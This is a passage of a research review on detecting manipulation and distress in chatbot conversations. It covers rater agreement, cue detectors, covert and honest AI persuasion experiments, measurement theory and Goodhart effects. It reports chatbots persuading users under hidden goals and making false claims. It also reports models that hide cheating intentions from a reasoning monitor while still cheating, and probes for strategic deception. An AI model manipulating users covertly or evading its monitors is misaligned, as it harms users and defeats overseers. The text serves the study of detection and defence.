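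In a pilot, two of the researchers independently labelled 100 of the chatbot's replies. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.352 to 0.486. A language model labelled the same replies, and its agreement with the researchers ranged from only 0.010 to 0.106.

The formula for kappa is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each mark 30 of 100 replies as manipulative. If they chose at random, they would mark about 9 of the same replies and both leave about 49 unmarked, so they would agree on about 58. If they actually agree on 76, kappa is (0.76 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.43, near the middle of the researchers' range. Even with this much agreement, both raters mark the same 18 replies, while only one of them marks each of another 24. Under the same assumptions, a classifier with a kappa of 0.106 would agree with a rater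 on about 62 replies, four more than expected by chance.

Smith and colleagues had the chatbot choose at most one tactic and one incentive before writing each reply, and the interface showed users that plan. In effect, they used a record of the chatbot's aims instead of trying to identify manipulation from the text. None of the 12 people who tried an early version rejected a label outright. This is encouraging, though people may be inclined to accept a label that comes with an explanation.

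The team then tested the interface on 488 adults. Participants who saw no warnings moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. Those who saw warnings, which began after the chatbot's third reply, moved 3.3 points. They also rated their trust in the chatbot's intentions at 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 among those who saw none. The experiment is good evidence that warnings help people resist a chatbot that is manipulating them, but weaker evidence that the labels were accurate, because no group received wrong or random labels, which might also have made people suspicious.

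On the hidden-influence account, a successful warning would end the manipulation, because the target would then know about it. The participants who saw warnings still moved slightly towards the chatbot's objective, though some of that movement may have come from replies they read before the first warning, or from arguments they found convincing. Fewer than one in 20 of their messages challenged the chatbot's motives, so a detector that relied on user complaints would have missed most of the manipulation, even among people who had been warned about it.

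### Whether narrower definitions would help

Raters have agreed much better in other studies, so the labels in the DISARM pilot might have been too broad. Kran and colleagues compared their three labelling models with human annotators on 1,680 examples. The ranges in the table cover the results for all three models.

| Pattern | Question for the rater | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful generation | Could the reply harm the user or society? | 0.90–0.98 |
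| Anthropomorphization | Does the chatbot present itself as a person or something else it is not? | 0.64–0.75 |
| User retention | Does it try to foster friendship? | 0.62–0.72 |
| Sycophancy | Is it even slightly untruthful, to reinforce the user's views? | 0.27–0.73 |
| Sneaking | Does it change the meaning of the user's text? | 0.42–0.56 |
| Brand bias | Does it make its own company or product seem better? | 0.44–0.49 |

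Raters agreed by far the most on the question about harm, which is the broadest of the six, and their agreement on the quite specific question about brands was among the worst, so narrowness does not explain these results. The difference is probably because the prompts for harmful generation are requests for something plainly harmful, so a rater mostly has to check whether the chatbot complied. To judge brand bias, a rater has to decide whether praise for a product goes beyond what it deserves, which is impossible to tell from the reply alone.

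The wording of a definition only partly explains how well a model's sycophancy labels match those of humans. All three models had the same instructions and conversations, but kappa was 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.27 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini still agreed with the humans on 89% of examples, because most replies were not sycophantic. Of the replies that either Gemini or the humans marked as sycophantic, both marked only 20%.

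Smith and colleagues reached much better agreement on a different task. Three of them sorted users' messages into 16 kinds of response, such as asking for sources or refusing a suggestion, and scored 0.82 to 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Since they agreed this well with 16 categories, the number of labels is unlikely to have been the problem in the pilot. A rater can see a request for sources in the message, but has to judge whether a compliment is flattery that serves a hidden aim. De Freitas and colleagues' coders, who agreed almost perfectly about farewell messages, could also apply their categories mostly from the wording.

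Practice may also have affected agreement. The researchers used 30 conversations to refine their guide for labeling users' messages, and discussed their disagreements, before measuring agreement on 20 new ones. They had also made the chatbot subtler after early testers found its manipulation too obvious, which would make its tactics harder to label.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving trained raters the same replies with two sets of instructions. Under one set, raters would judge whether a reply is manipulative. Under the other, they would answer narrower questions, such as whether the reply mentions guilt or leaves out a stated risk. The DISARM chatbot would suit this experiment because it records the tactic it plans to use. Researchers could then check whether the narrower questions made raters' answers match the recorded tactic more often, or only made raters agree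 more with each other.

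## Reaching the same effect by a route the detector does not watch

A detector trained on raters' labels of which replies mention guilt would miss manipulation that works some other way, even if the raters agreed perfectly. Suppose a companion-app company blocks every farewell that its detector flags as a guilt trip. The app could still keep people chatting by hinting that it has something to tell them. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, such hints prolonged conversations, partly by making people curious.

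Guilt and curiosity are two routes to the same result, where a route is a causal path by which an influence brings about a belief, feeling or action. The example can be extended into a general argument:

1. A detector responds to signs of particular routes.
2. Other routes lead to the same harmful effect.
3. Those other routes lack the signs.
4. Something, such as a model's training or a persuader's choices, favours the routes that lack them.

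If all of this is true, the number of flags will fall but harm will not, and the company may mistake the drop for success. Good evidence shows that influence can work without the usual cues. It is much less clear that influence is as powerful without them, or that anything pushes it towards routes the detector does not watch.

### Sensitivity and the mix of routes

A detector that catches some routes more often than others has no fixed sensitivity. Its overall sensitivity depends on how common each route is:

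sensitivity = the sum, over all routes, of (the route's share of true cases × the share of its cases that the detector flags)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of harmful conversations in which the influence takes one route and 10% of those in which it takes another. If 900 of 1,000 harmful conversations involve the first route, the detector flags 810 of them and 10 of the other 100, or 820 in total. If only 200 involve the first route, it flags 180 of them and 80 of the other 800, or 260 in total. Sensitivity has dropped from 82% to 26%, although the detector and the number of harmful conversations are the same. A company that still assumed 82% would estimate from those 260 correct flags that only about 317 conversations were harmful.

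Precision would fall too. Suppose the 1,000 harmful conversations are among 100,000 in total, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. There are then 990 false alarms both before and after the change, and precision drops from 45% to 21%. The company's reviewers might notice this, but they could easily conclude that the harm had become rarer, since that also lowers precision.

Reading conversations that the detector had not flagged would help distinguish the two explanations. A random sample of 1,000 would include about two harmful conversations before the change and seven or eight after it. Because these numbers are so small, reviewers would need to read several thousand conversations and recognise kinds of manipulation that their instructions might not describe.

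The calculation also assumes that influence does as much harm on the new route as on the old one. Suppose instead that 700 attempts move to the poorly watched route and only half of them work there. The number of harmful conversations then falls from 1,000 to 650, and the detector flags 225 of them. Flags have fallen by 73% and harm by 35%. The improvement would be real, but the company would overestimate it. The argument therefore depends on how well the unmarked routes work, as well as on whether they exist.

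### Many causes of one state

The argument resembles the population theorists' claim that different bodily patterns can make up the same kind of state. But neither supports the other, because bodily patterns are part of the state, whereas routes cause it.

The finding that heart rates vary in anger is not evidence that manipulation has many routes. That evidence has to come from studies of influence, because the bodily signs of an emotion can vary independently of the ways to cause it. If guilt always came with one bodily pattern that nothing else produced, an app could still make its users feel guilty by pleading, sulking or claiming to be lonely, and a person-side detector that recorded the pattern would catch all three. If guilt had no consistent pattern but apps only ever caused it with one particular sentence, a person-side detector might miss most cases, while a message-side detector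 could catch every one.

The sensitivity formula also applies when a detector misses some bodily patterns of guilt, with patterns in place of routes, but the remedy differs. The developer then needs more sensors or more varied training examples. When the detector misses some causes of guilt, the developer can instead measure the guilt, if it is measurable, or what people do because of it.

Measuring the user's emotional state also has problems. The imaginary guilt detector would flag a user who felt guilty about forgetting her mother's birthday, because it measures guilt without identifying the cause. It would miss the app's hint that it has something to say, which works through curiosity. If the company is worried that people stay longer than they meant to, it has to measure how long they stay.

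### What a cue detector responds to

Message-side detectors that look for listed cues are designed to catch particular routes. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model check each chatbot reply for eight cues, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, false urgency and "othering and maligning" (turning people against an out-group). On clear examples labelled by outside experts, the model was right 94.8% of the time and caught 93.8% of the cues. On a harder set, it agreed with human labels only 57.3% of the time.

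Neither figure measures how much manipulation would get past the model by using none of the eight cues. The harder set came from replies that an earlier version of the model had flagged, so it contained only difficult examples of the listed cues.

Other detectors are less tied to particular routes. A language model given a broad definition of manipulation and the whole conversation may recognise a tactic that nobody listed. A detector that measures outcomes would register the effect whichever route produced it.

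### More cues, similar outcomes

Akbulut and colleagues also compared how often a chatbot used manipulative cues with how much it changed people. They told one version of Gemini 3 Pro to use these cues to pursue a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. They gave another version the hidden goal without telling it to use the cues, and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A third group of participants read one-sided arguments on cards instead of talking to a chatbot.

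In the public policy experiments, the results were as follows. The percentages for participants come from the study's counts.

| Result | Chatbot told to manipulate | Chatbot with only a hidden goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that contained a cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | Not applicable |
| Participants whose existing view became much stronger | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Participants who changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
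| Participants who agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Participants who agreed to donate | 15% | 15% | 12% |

The chatbot instructed to manipulate used cues more than three times as often as the other chatbot, but the two did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. Both did better than the cards on every outcome except donations, where the differences were not significant. A detector that counted cues would have ranked the first chatbot as far more dangerous, although both changed people by about the same amount.

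The chatbot with only a hidden goal still used some cues, so the comparison is between many cues and few. Each conversation had at least five replies. If cues were spread at random, about 37% of five-reply conversations with that chatbot would contain at least one cue, compared with 84% for the other chatbot. A few cues might produce most of the effect, with further ones adding little.

The pattern also did not hold everywhere. In the finance experiments, 49% of eligible participants moved much further towards the investment they already preferred after talking to the chatbot instructed to manipulate, against 42% with the chatbot that had only a hidden goal. In the health experiments, where participants chose between two invented supplements, the figures were 59% and 50%. The chatbot instructed to manipulate also got 55% of those who preferred the other supplement to switch, against 41%.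 All three differences were significant. The chatbot with only a hidden goal did worse than the cards at strengthening people's preference for a supplement, so if it was using an unmarked route in those conversations, the route did not work well.

Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, because they had validated their cue detector only there. The extra influence in finance and health might therefore have come from the cues or from something else the instructions changed, such as how forcefully the chatbot argued.

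In the policy conversations, people whose chatbot appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs or act as it encouraged. People were more likely to change their beliefs when the chatbot maligned an out-group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. The researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, and the direction of cause is uncertain, since a chatbot might appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting its arguments. Still, the result is a reason to check whether a cue, such as an appeal to fear, predicts any effect before giving it much weight in a detector.

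### Information as a route

Most of the persuasion may have come from facts rather than from guilt or fear. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. They assigned each model one of eight strategies at random. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinions most, by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3 points, and models told to reframe the issue in moral terms moved them less than that.

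Across all experimental conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in how much the models persuaded people. This is a correlation, and models that make more claims may differ in other ways. A later experiment comes closer to testing the cause. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, limited an AI system to messages as short and slow as those of elite human debaters. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its 4.1-point lead over coached debaters disappeared. The limit also changed the conversation's length and pace, so the drop in claims may not fully explain the result.

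Giving people a lot of facts was the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions. None of Akbulut and colleagues' eight cues covers it, so their cue detector could miss it.

A detector of false claims would catch some of this influence. In the 2025 experiments, 38% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were inaccurate when it was told to use information, compared with 22% when it was told to use other strategies. But it is not clear that the false claims were what persuaded people. A model told to use fabricated information was no more persuasive than one given the ordinary information instruction. This was a weak test, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

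Asking users whether a chatbot had lied to them would not help much in detecting inaccurate claims. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

### Honest arguments and misleading ones

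A defender of cue detectors can reply that some of these conversations should not be flagged. Akbulut and colleagues' definition of manipulation excludes rational persuasion, which offers facts and sound reasons without hiding its aim. If a chatbot openly changes someone's mind about a railway by giving true and relevant reasons, a manipulation detector should not flag the conversation. Akbulut and colleagues' outcome measures would still count the change.

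This is a strong objection to the argument from other routes, because a critic who says a detector has missed something has to show that the unmarked influence was harmful or manipulative in its own right. The critic could define the harm by its outcome. If a chatbot's accurate arguments lead a pensioner to put her savings into a fund that is too risky for her, she is worse off however honest the arguments were. But a detector built to find manipulation would then be the wrong tool, even with more cues on its list.

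The other way is to find influence that is manipulative without showing the usual cues. For example, a salesman can mislead a buyer by quoting only an investment fund's best years. On some accounts, a chatbot's hidden goal may be enough to make its influence manipulative, however accurate its arguments are.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, come close to testing the salesman's method. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. When GPT-4o argued for the theory, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, and 22.8% of the model's checkable claims were false. In a separate experiment, they told the model to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments. False claims fell to 5.9%, but belief still rose by 4.55 points.

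The researchers fact-checked the theories and found that about nine in ten were false. The model therefore made people more confident in mostly false theories while making few false claims. Those false claims may explain part of the effect, but selective use of true claims probably explains some of it too. A detector that checked each claim separately would miss this selective use.

The same result is also evidence against the argument that closing off one route only diverts influence to others. Both versions of the model were trying to persuade. The instruction to be truthful ruled out outright falsehood for one version but left it free to use any honest or misleading argument it could find. That version still lost about three-fifths of its effect. If the routes had been interchangeable, it would have made up the loss. The researchers recruited the comparison groups separately, but a difference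 this large is unlikely to be due to recruitment alone.

### Changing minds and getting signatures

Routes that are interchangeable for one effect may not be for another. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tried to get people in Britain to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The larger of their two experiments compared eight strategies with a chat about a neutral subject. The strategies included arousing emotion, helping people plan how they would act, starting with small commitments and giving information about the issue, and the eighth let the model combine the others.

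All eight strategies raised signing, by amounts ranging from 16.2 percentage points for the information strategy to 23.7 for the combined strategy. A detector that looked only for emotional appeals would have missed seven of them, except where the combined strategy used emotion, even though these figures suggest they can achieve much the same effect.

All eight strategies may have worked mainly by the same route. Participants did report the feelings and thoughts that each strategy was meant to produce, which is some evidence of separate routes. But every strategy also involved several minutes of conversation about the petition, which the control group did not discuss at all. Much of the 16-point effect might therefore have come from hearing about a good cause and being asked to sign. If so, a detector could watch for that shared route.

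The effect on attitudes toward the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, depending on the strategy, and the strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Information was among the best for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. The strategies changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but affected signing mainly among those who already did.

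A developer who tested cues against changes in opinion could therefore end up with a poor detector of pressure to act. A critic who claims that an unmarked route reaches "the same effect" has to say whether the effect is a belief, a signature or a payment. How long the effect lasts matters too. In the study with debaters, AI systems moved opinions by 12.9 points at first, but the shift was only 1.9 points when the researchers contacted the same people five to ten months later.

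### Eight weeks of covert argument

The best evidence that an unmarked route can be weak comes from a field experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had 3,160 American voters use a general-purpose chatbot they had built. After four weeks, they assigned some of the voters to a version that argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. This version argued only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation, and it did not reveal its aim. Other voters used the ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

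Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, opinions shifted by about 1 percentage point after the covert argument and 21 after the open conversation. The 1-point shift was not statistically significant, but the small change in the overall measure was.

Part of the difference arose because the covert group rarely saw the argument. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw the argument at all. But the estimated effect on those who did was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for the argument later received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few openings, but didn't change their minds any more. The covert arguments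 were also shorter. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Timing could exaggerate the contrast, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, when persuasion is strongest. They therefore looked at people who had an opening for the covert argument in the 24 hours before the final survey. Among those the argument reached, the estimated effect was 0.14 standard deviations, still only about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. This estimate is only a rough guide, because they chose the analysis after seeing the data and it compares people partly by their own behaviour.

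The experiment compares a hidden aim with an open one, not messages that contain manipulative cues with messages that lack them. If manipulation means hidden influence, only the covert chatbot manipulated anyone, and the 21-point shift was ordinary persuasion. A company that adopted this definition would build a detector for the smaller effect.

The result may also not apply where users raise the subject themselves. Few people discuss basic income with a chatbot, but a companion app can try to influence users whenever they say goodbye, and an investment chatbot can do so whenever they ask about a fund. In Akbulut and colleagues' finance experiments, 42% of eligible participants moved much further towards their preferred investment after talking to the chatbot that had only a hidden goal, compared with 17% of those who read cards. Velez and colleagues found a similar effect when they paid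 participants to discuss social media. An instruction to present social media favourably moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with an instruction to be balanced.

Velez and colleagues deliberately made the chatbot restrained, changed only its instructions and did not train it to persuade, which are further reasons not to treat one point as a limit on covert influence. But they also chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, and added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. Their result is good evidence that a company could not easily change political opinions by slipping brief arguments into everyday chats.

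### Signs outside a single message

A route that lacks the signs one detector looks for may have others. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot tells people. An auditor could send the chatbot the same questions every week and check whether its answers had begun to favour one side. Each answer might look reasonable on its own, and the change would show only when the auditor compared answers from different weeks.

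Users in the covert group also rated the chatbot 0.13 standard deviations higher than the control group did for "trying to persuade" them, and 0.12 higher for bias. These differences are too small to identify a particular conversation as manipulative, but a survey of a few thousand users could reveal a change.

Some signs are easy to detect but of little use. A program can count the claims in a message, and messages with more claims tend to be more persuasive. But a careful answer to a question about tax or kidney disease also contains many claims. A detector that flagged every message with many claims would catch more persuasion by information, but it would also raise many false alarms, most of them for replies that people had asked for and needed.

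### What would favour the unmarked routes

Routes without signs could exist for years without causing the fall in flags that the argument predicts. Something has to move influence onto them.

A persuader who knows what a detector flags has a reason to avoid it. Training could also teach a model to avoid being flagged, without anyone intending it. If a developer rewards a model for producing fewer flags, the reward is the same whether the model stops manipulating people or only stops showing the signs the detector looks for. Anthropic has the same worry about training a model not to express negative emotion. None of the persuasion experiments described here trained a model against a manipulation detector, so they do not show how often training would remove the signs but leave the influence.

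Training a chatbot to be more persuasive might change how it persuades, even without a detector. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which of several replies would persuade someone most, and had the chatbot send that one. Among the open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points. It also added about one checkable claim per conversation and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Nobody had told the system to prefer information or to be less accurate. If appeals to guilt put people off, the same kind of selection could remove those appeals from a chatbot's replies while making it more persuasive.

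Training on users' preferences might also favour covert influence. Velez and colleagues took opening messages from the covert conversations and generated new replies to them using the instructions for open persuasion. A model that predicts which replies people will like scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the open ones. Real users may judge differently, especially over several weeks. People in the covert group were slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it to a friend, so a company that cared about keeping customers would have a reason to stop using covert influence.

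Pressure for results can also push persuaders towards methods that a detector can catch. Selection for effect would favour outright falsehood over selective truth if Costello and colleagues' finding that falsehood worked better holds more widely. In the health experiments, it would favour the chatbot instructed to manipulate. Someone who wants to change many votes has more reason to seek long, open conversations than to hide a sentence about basic income in a reply about household bills. In such cases, a persuader who avoids the detector may have to accept a smaller effect.

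Researchers could test the argument by training two versions of a chatbot to promote the same harmless choice, such as one of two free museum exhibitions, and penalising only one version when the detector flags it. They would randomly assign people to one of these versions or to a neutral chatbot, and measure flags and choices. If the penalty reduced flags but people's choices shifted just as much, the argument would hold for that detector. If flags and the shift in choices both fell, the sizes of the two falls would show how much of the influence the penalty had prevented and how much had moved to routes the detector does not watch.

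## Whether a detector can be sound before the theory is settled

Researchers could run the museum experiment without defining manipulation, because they would only have to count flags and choices. An engineer might conclude that detectors don't need theory at all, just as insurers predict which drivers will crash without a theory of recklessness. On this view, a distress detector only has to predict something people care about, such as which users will harm themselves. If it does that well, it doesn't matter whether distress is a feeling, an illness or a network of symptoms.

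### When prediction is enough

The argument works for some detectors. Suppose a hospital wants a detector to predict which patients will come back within 30 days of an overdose. The outcome has a definition and a date, staff record it without seeing the detector's score, and psychologists who disagree about distress would count the same cases. The hospital can test the detector on next year's patients. If it identifies more of the returning patients than doctors do, and a follow-up call helps them, a theory of distress would add little.

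A detector still has to predict the outcome that matters. Future costs are well defined too, but in Jacobs and Wallach's example they were a poor guide to which patients needed extra care. The hospital's detector would likewise have no data on second overdoses among people who stayed at home.

Most harm detectors predict raters' labels rather than later events, so it matters who the raters were. Misinformation classifiers often score above 90% on standard measures, but their developers obtained labels in different ways, as the philosopher Yee describes in *Machine Learning, Misinformation, and Citizen Science*. One team used lists of unreliable sources compiled by journalists and researchers, and another paid crowd workers. A team studying climate denial recruited 30 volunteers from a website that rebuts climate myths. Developers of a detector for fake images on the Chinese platform Weibo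 relied on Weibo and on Xinhua, the state news agency. A classifier that matched Xinhua's verdicts perfectly would predict what Xinhua rejects, which is useful to know but doesn't establish what is false.

Yee separates a concept's legitimacy, meaning whether a theory justifies it, from a classifier's validity. A valid classifier must track the concept and produce results that suit the preferences and goals of the people it affects. The second requirement is debatable, because many users would be happy with an outrage detector that flagged only their opponents.

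A detector may also stop working when the setting changes. One trained on American students might learn that distressed people mention therapists and medication, and would miss Kleinman's patients in Hunan, who complained of headaches. A theory helps a developer guess which features will still work in a new setting. If distress means struggling to cope, descriptions of not coping should be useful in most places, while mentions of a therapist should not. A developer without a theory can instead collect new labels in each setting, which is reasonable if labels are cheap and the raters there can be trusted.

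### How thermometers improved

Still, a detector may be sound before the theory is settled. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes how scientists built good thermometers before they agreed on what heat was. They faced a circular problem. To check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, they needed to know the temperature, and for that they needed a thermometer.

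Investigators first judged temperature by touch, which is crude but usually right about which of two things is hotter. They could then use instruments that matched touch in clear cases to correct it in others, as when one hand feels a basin of water as warm and the other feels it as cool. To put numbers on the scale, they needed reference points that were always at the same temperature. Early proposals included the melting of butter and the heat of the human body. Even boiling water proved unreliable, because water can get well past its usual boiling point before it boils. They used the steam above it instead because its temperature was steadier.

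Thermometers filled with different fluids could agree at the freezing and boiling points of water but disagree in between. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to compare them without relying on a theory of heat. He reasoned that thermometers of one type should at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even when he changed the density of the air inside, so he preferred air. Lord Kelvin's theoretical definition of temperature came at about the same time, and physicists later used it to correct the air thermometer. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which each stage starts from an imperfect standard and improves it.

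### Fixed points for distress and manipulation

Thermometry had advantages that harm detection may lack. Ice melts at nearly the same temperature in any laboratory. Investigators could also put two thermometers in one bath and assume it had a single temperature, so two different readings could not both be right. Water also does not adapt to evade measurement, as the behavior that a harm detector monitors might.

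People can usually tell whether they feel worse than they did yesterday, which gives researchers a rough ordering of distress to start from. But distress has no fixed reference point like the melting point of ice. A bereavement can devastate one person and relieve another, and researchers cannot ethically cause severe distress to calibrate an instrument. Distress also may not be a single quantity. If it is a network of symptoms, a user who sleeps badly but feels hopeful and one who sleeps well but feels hopeless may not belong on one scale.

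Cases of manipulation are harder to rank, since philosophers disagree about whether Mike's guilt trip counts as manipulation. But researchers can produce clear cases, as Smith and colleagues did with their chatbot. Covert, misleading sales pitches could serve as one fixed point and open, honest advice as the other. Guilt trips would fall between them, where detectors could still disagree.

Regnault's method is only partly useful for detectors. A developer can run two detectors over one transcript, much like putting two thermometers in one bath. But detectors can share an error, as Yue and Vance's language models did with the word "you", and comparing them only with each other might not reveal it.

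Chang's example is a case where measurement succeeded. Phrenologists also measured skulls carefully, and more precise calipers would not have made their theory correct. Chang's history is a good reason to start building detectors before the theory is settled, but a developer should be prepared to find that the readings never converge.

Yee describes a similar cycle of correction for classifiers. After seeing the results, people can accept them, change the labels on particular examples or revise the concept. Revising the concept might improve it, or might only make the classifier look better. The economists Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement in the Age of AI*, recommend developing a category on one sample and measuring it on another, which would help show which has happened.

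### Comparing rival definitions

Developers who cannot settle on a definition can apply several to the same data, as McBain and colleagues did with their narrow and broad counts of mental health conversations. The second definition took little computing, but it left them without a single headline figure, and readers still have to decide which count answers their question.

Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Construct Validity*, outline a way to use more than two definitions. Researchers list candidate measures and state in advance how a good measure should behave. They discard the candidates that fail, then report how much the answer varies among those that pass:

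reported range = the smallest to the largest β(*m*), over every measure *m* that passes

Here β(*m*) is the result obtained with measure *m*, such as the effect of a chatbot update on distress. Suppose researchers require a measure to have a correlation of at least 0.4 with the K6 questionnaire and between −0.2 and 0.2 with message length. They also require people who recently called a crisis line to score at least half a standard deviation higher than others. The figures below are invented.

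| What the measure counts as distress | Correlation with K6 | Correlation with length | Crisis callers' extra score (SD) | Passes | Effect of the update (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying one feels bad | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.6 | Yes | −0.08 |
| Describing a failure to cope | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.03 |
| Unexplained bodily complaints | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.10 |
| Any negative wording | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.4 | No | −0.20 |
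| Number of problems mentioned | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.6 | No | 0.15 |

The researchers would report an effect between −0.08 and 0.10, before allowing for sampling error. They would not know whether the update had reduced or increased distress, but anyone who used only the first measure would have reported an improvement.

The method depends on the researchers' list and their cut-offs. Most K6 questions are about feelings, so requiring agreement with it favours theories that treat distress as a feeling. Dell and Rambachan accept that validation cannot go on forever, and prefer a few well-measured requirements to many poorly justified ones. They also warn that when definitions are easy to produce, researchers can easily keep trying new ones until one gives the result they want. Publishing the list before looking at the effects would help prevent that.

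### Keeping raters' disagreement

Developers usually combine several raters' labels by majority vote. If five of nine raters call a guilt trip manipulative, the classifier is trained to call it manipulative, just as if all nine had agreed. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, instead trained one model to predict each rater's label separately. They tested it on seven tasks, one on hate speech and six on Ekman's basic emotions. It matched or beat models trained on majority labels, and its uncertainty corresponded more closely to the raters' disagreement.

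The loss in accuracy is small, but the method requires a record of which rater gave each label, and enough labels from each rater for the model to learn from. A company still has to decide what to do when the model predicts a five-to-four split. It might show a mild warning then and keep stronger measures for near-unanimous cases.

Dell and Rambachan treat disagreement as a sign that the definition, the procedure or the standard of comparison may need clarifying. That is often true, and clearer instructions should then help. But if raters disagree about whether manipulation must be hidden, clarifying the instructions can only mean choosing a theory for them. Keeping each rater's labels preserves a record of the dispute but does not correct errors that all the raters share.

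### Combining evidence and personal baselines

Researchers can use each of three measures, the message, the user's self-report and the outcome, to correct the other two. De Freitas and colleagues had to record all three to rule out guilt as the reason their guilt-tripping farewells worked. No company could run such an experiment on every live conversation, but it could run one occasionally to check a detector that uses only messages.

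Averaging the three into one score would lose much of the benefit. A strong appeal to guilt and a user who reports no guilt would produce a middling score, hiding the conflict. In Phang and colleagues' experiment, a similar conflict between classifiers and surveys showed that emotional conversation was a poor sign of dependence.

Another response is to compare people with themselves. In *Critical Slowing Down as a Personalized Early Warning Signal for Depression* (2016), Wichers, Groot and colleagues followed a man with a history of depression for 239 days while he gradually came off his antidepressant and completed 1,478 short questionnaires. Before his symptoms rose sharply, his mood in each questionnaire became more like his mood in the one before. The researchers could see this change only because they knew his usual pattern. Few people would complete that many questionnaires, and one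 relapse in one man cannot show how often the same sign would be a false alarm.

A chatbot could build a baseline from a user's ordinary messages instead. But it would have no baseline for a new user, and if someone was already in despair in the first week, despair would look normal. The company would also have to keep months of private conversations.

### Testing on unfamiliar routes

A developer can estimate how well a detector will handle a new form of manipulation by leaving some forms out of its training and testing it on those. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test for deception by a language model in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, using examples such as answers the model had been told to make true or false, then tested it on more realistic deception, including a model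 that concealed insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, the classifier caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

The result is encouraging because the test cases looked very different from the training examples. But the researchers considered the performance too weak for a robust defence. The method also needs access to the model's activations and a new realistic scenario for each form of deception. A salesman who quotes only true figures might not produce the pattern that the classifier learned from false answers.

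Researchers could test a manipulation detector directly by training it on 16 of Smith and colleagues' 17 tactics, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each tactic. The average drop in sensitivity would be a rough estimate of the drop to expect on a new tactic. The estimate would probably be too optimistic, because one team thought of all 17 tactics, and a persuader may find something the team did not.

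### When people and models adapt

Even a well-tested detector can lose its validity once a company acts on its output. Dell and Rambachan point out that a measure may be valid for describing people but not for making decisions about them, because people change their behaviour in response. This is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target.

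Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *#thyghgapp*, studied what happened after Instagram restricted searches for tags that promoted eating disorders. In 2.5 million posts, they found that users invented misspelled versions of the tags, and that the misspellings grew more elaborate over time. Participation and support were 15–30% higher in the communities that used the new spellings, and their content focused more on self-harm. Counting only the original tags would have made the problem appear to shrink.

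Users with nothing to gain from deceiving anyone may also adapt. If a teenager learns that mentioning suicide alerts his parents, he may stop mentioning it. The number of flags would fall, and the company would know less about him.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), OpenAI researchers used one language model to read another's written reasoning and flag plans to cheat on programming tasks. When they penalised the flagged plans heavily, the monitored model learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning but still cheated at a significant rate. The experiment concerned cheating, not manipulation, but it shows that training against a detector can remove the signs of a behaviour without stopping it.

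A company can check whether its detector remains valid by keeping one measure out of training and out of all decisions about users, and regularly comparing it with the detector. If the detector's flags fall while the separate measure stays level, the detector has probably lost validity. The drawback is that the company must not use this measure, its most trustworthy one, to improve the product.

### European limits on emotion recognition and manipulation

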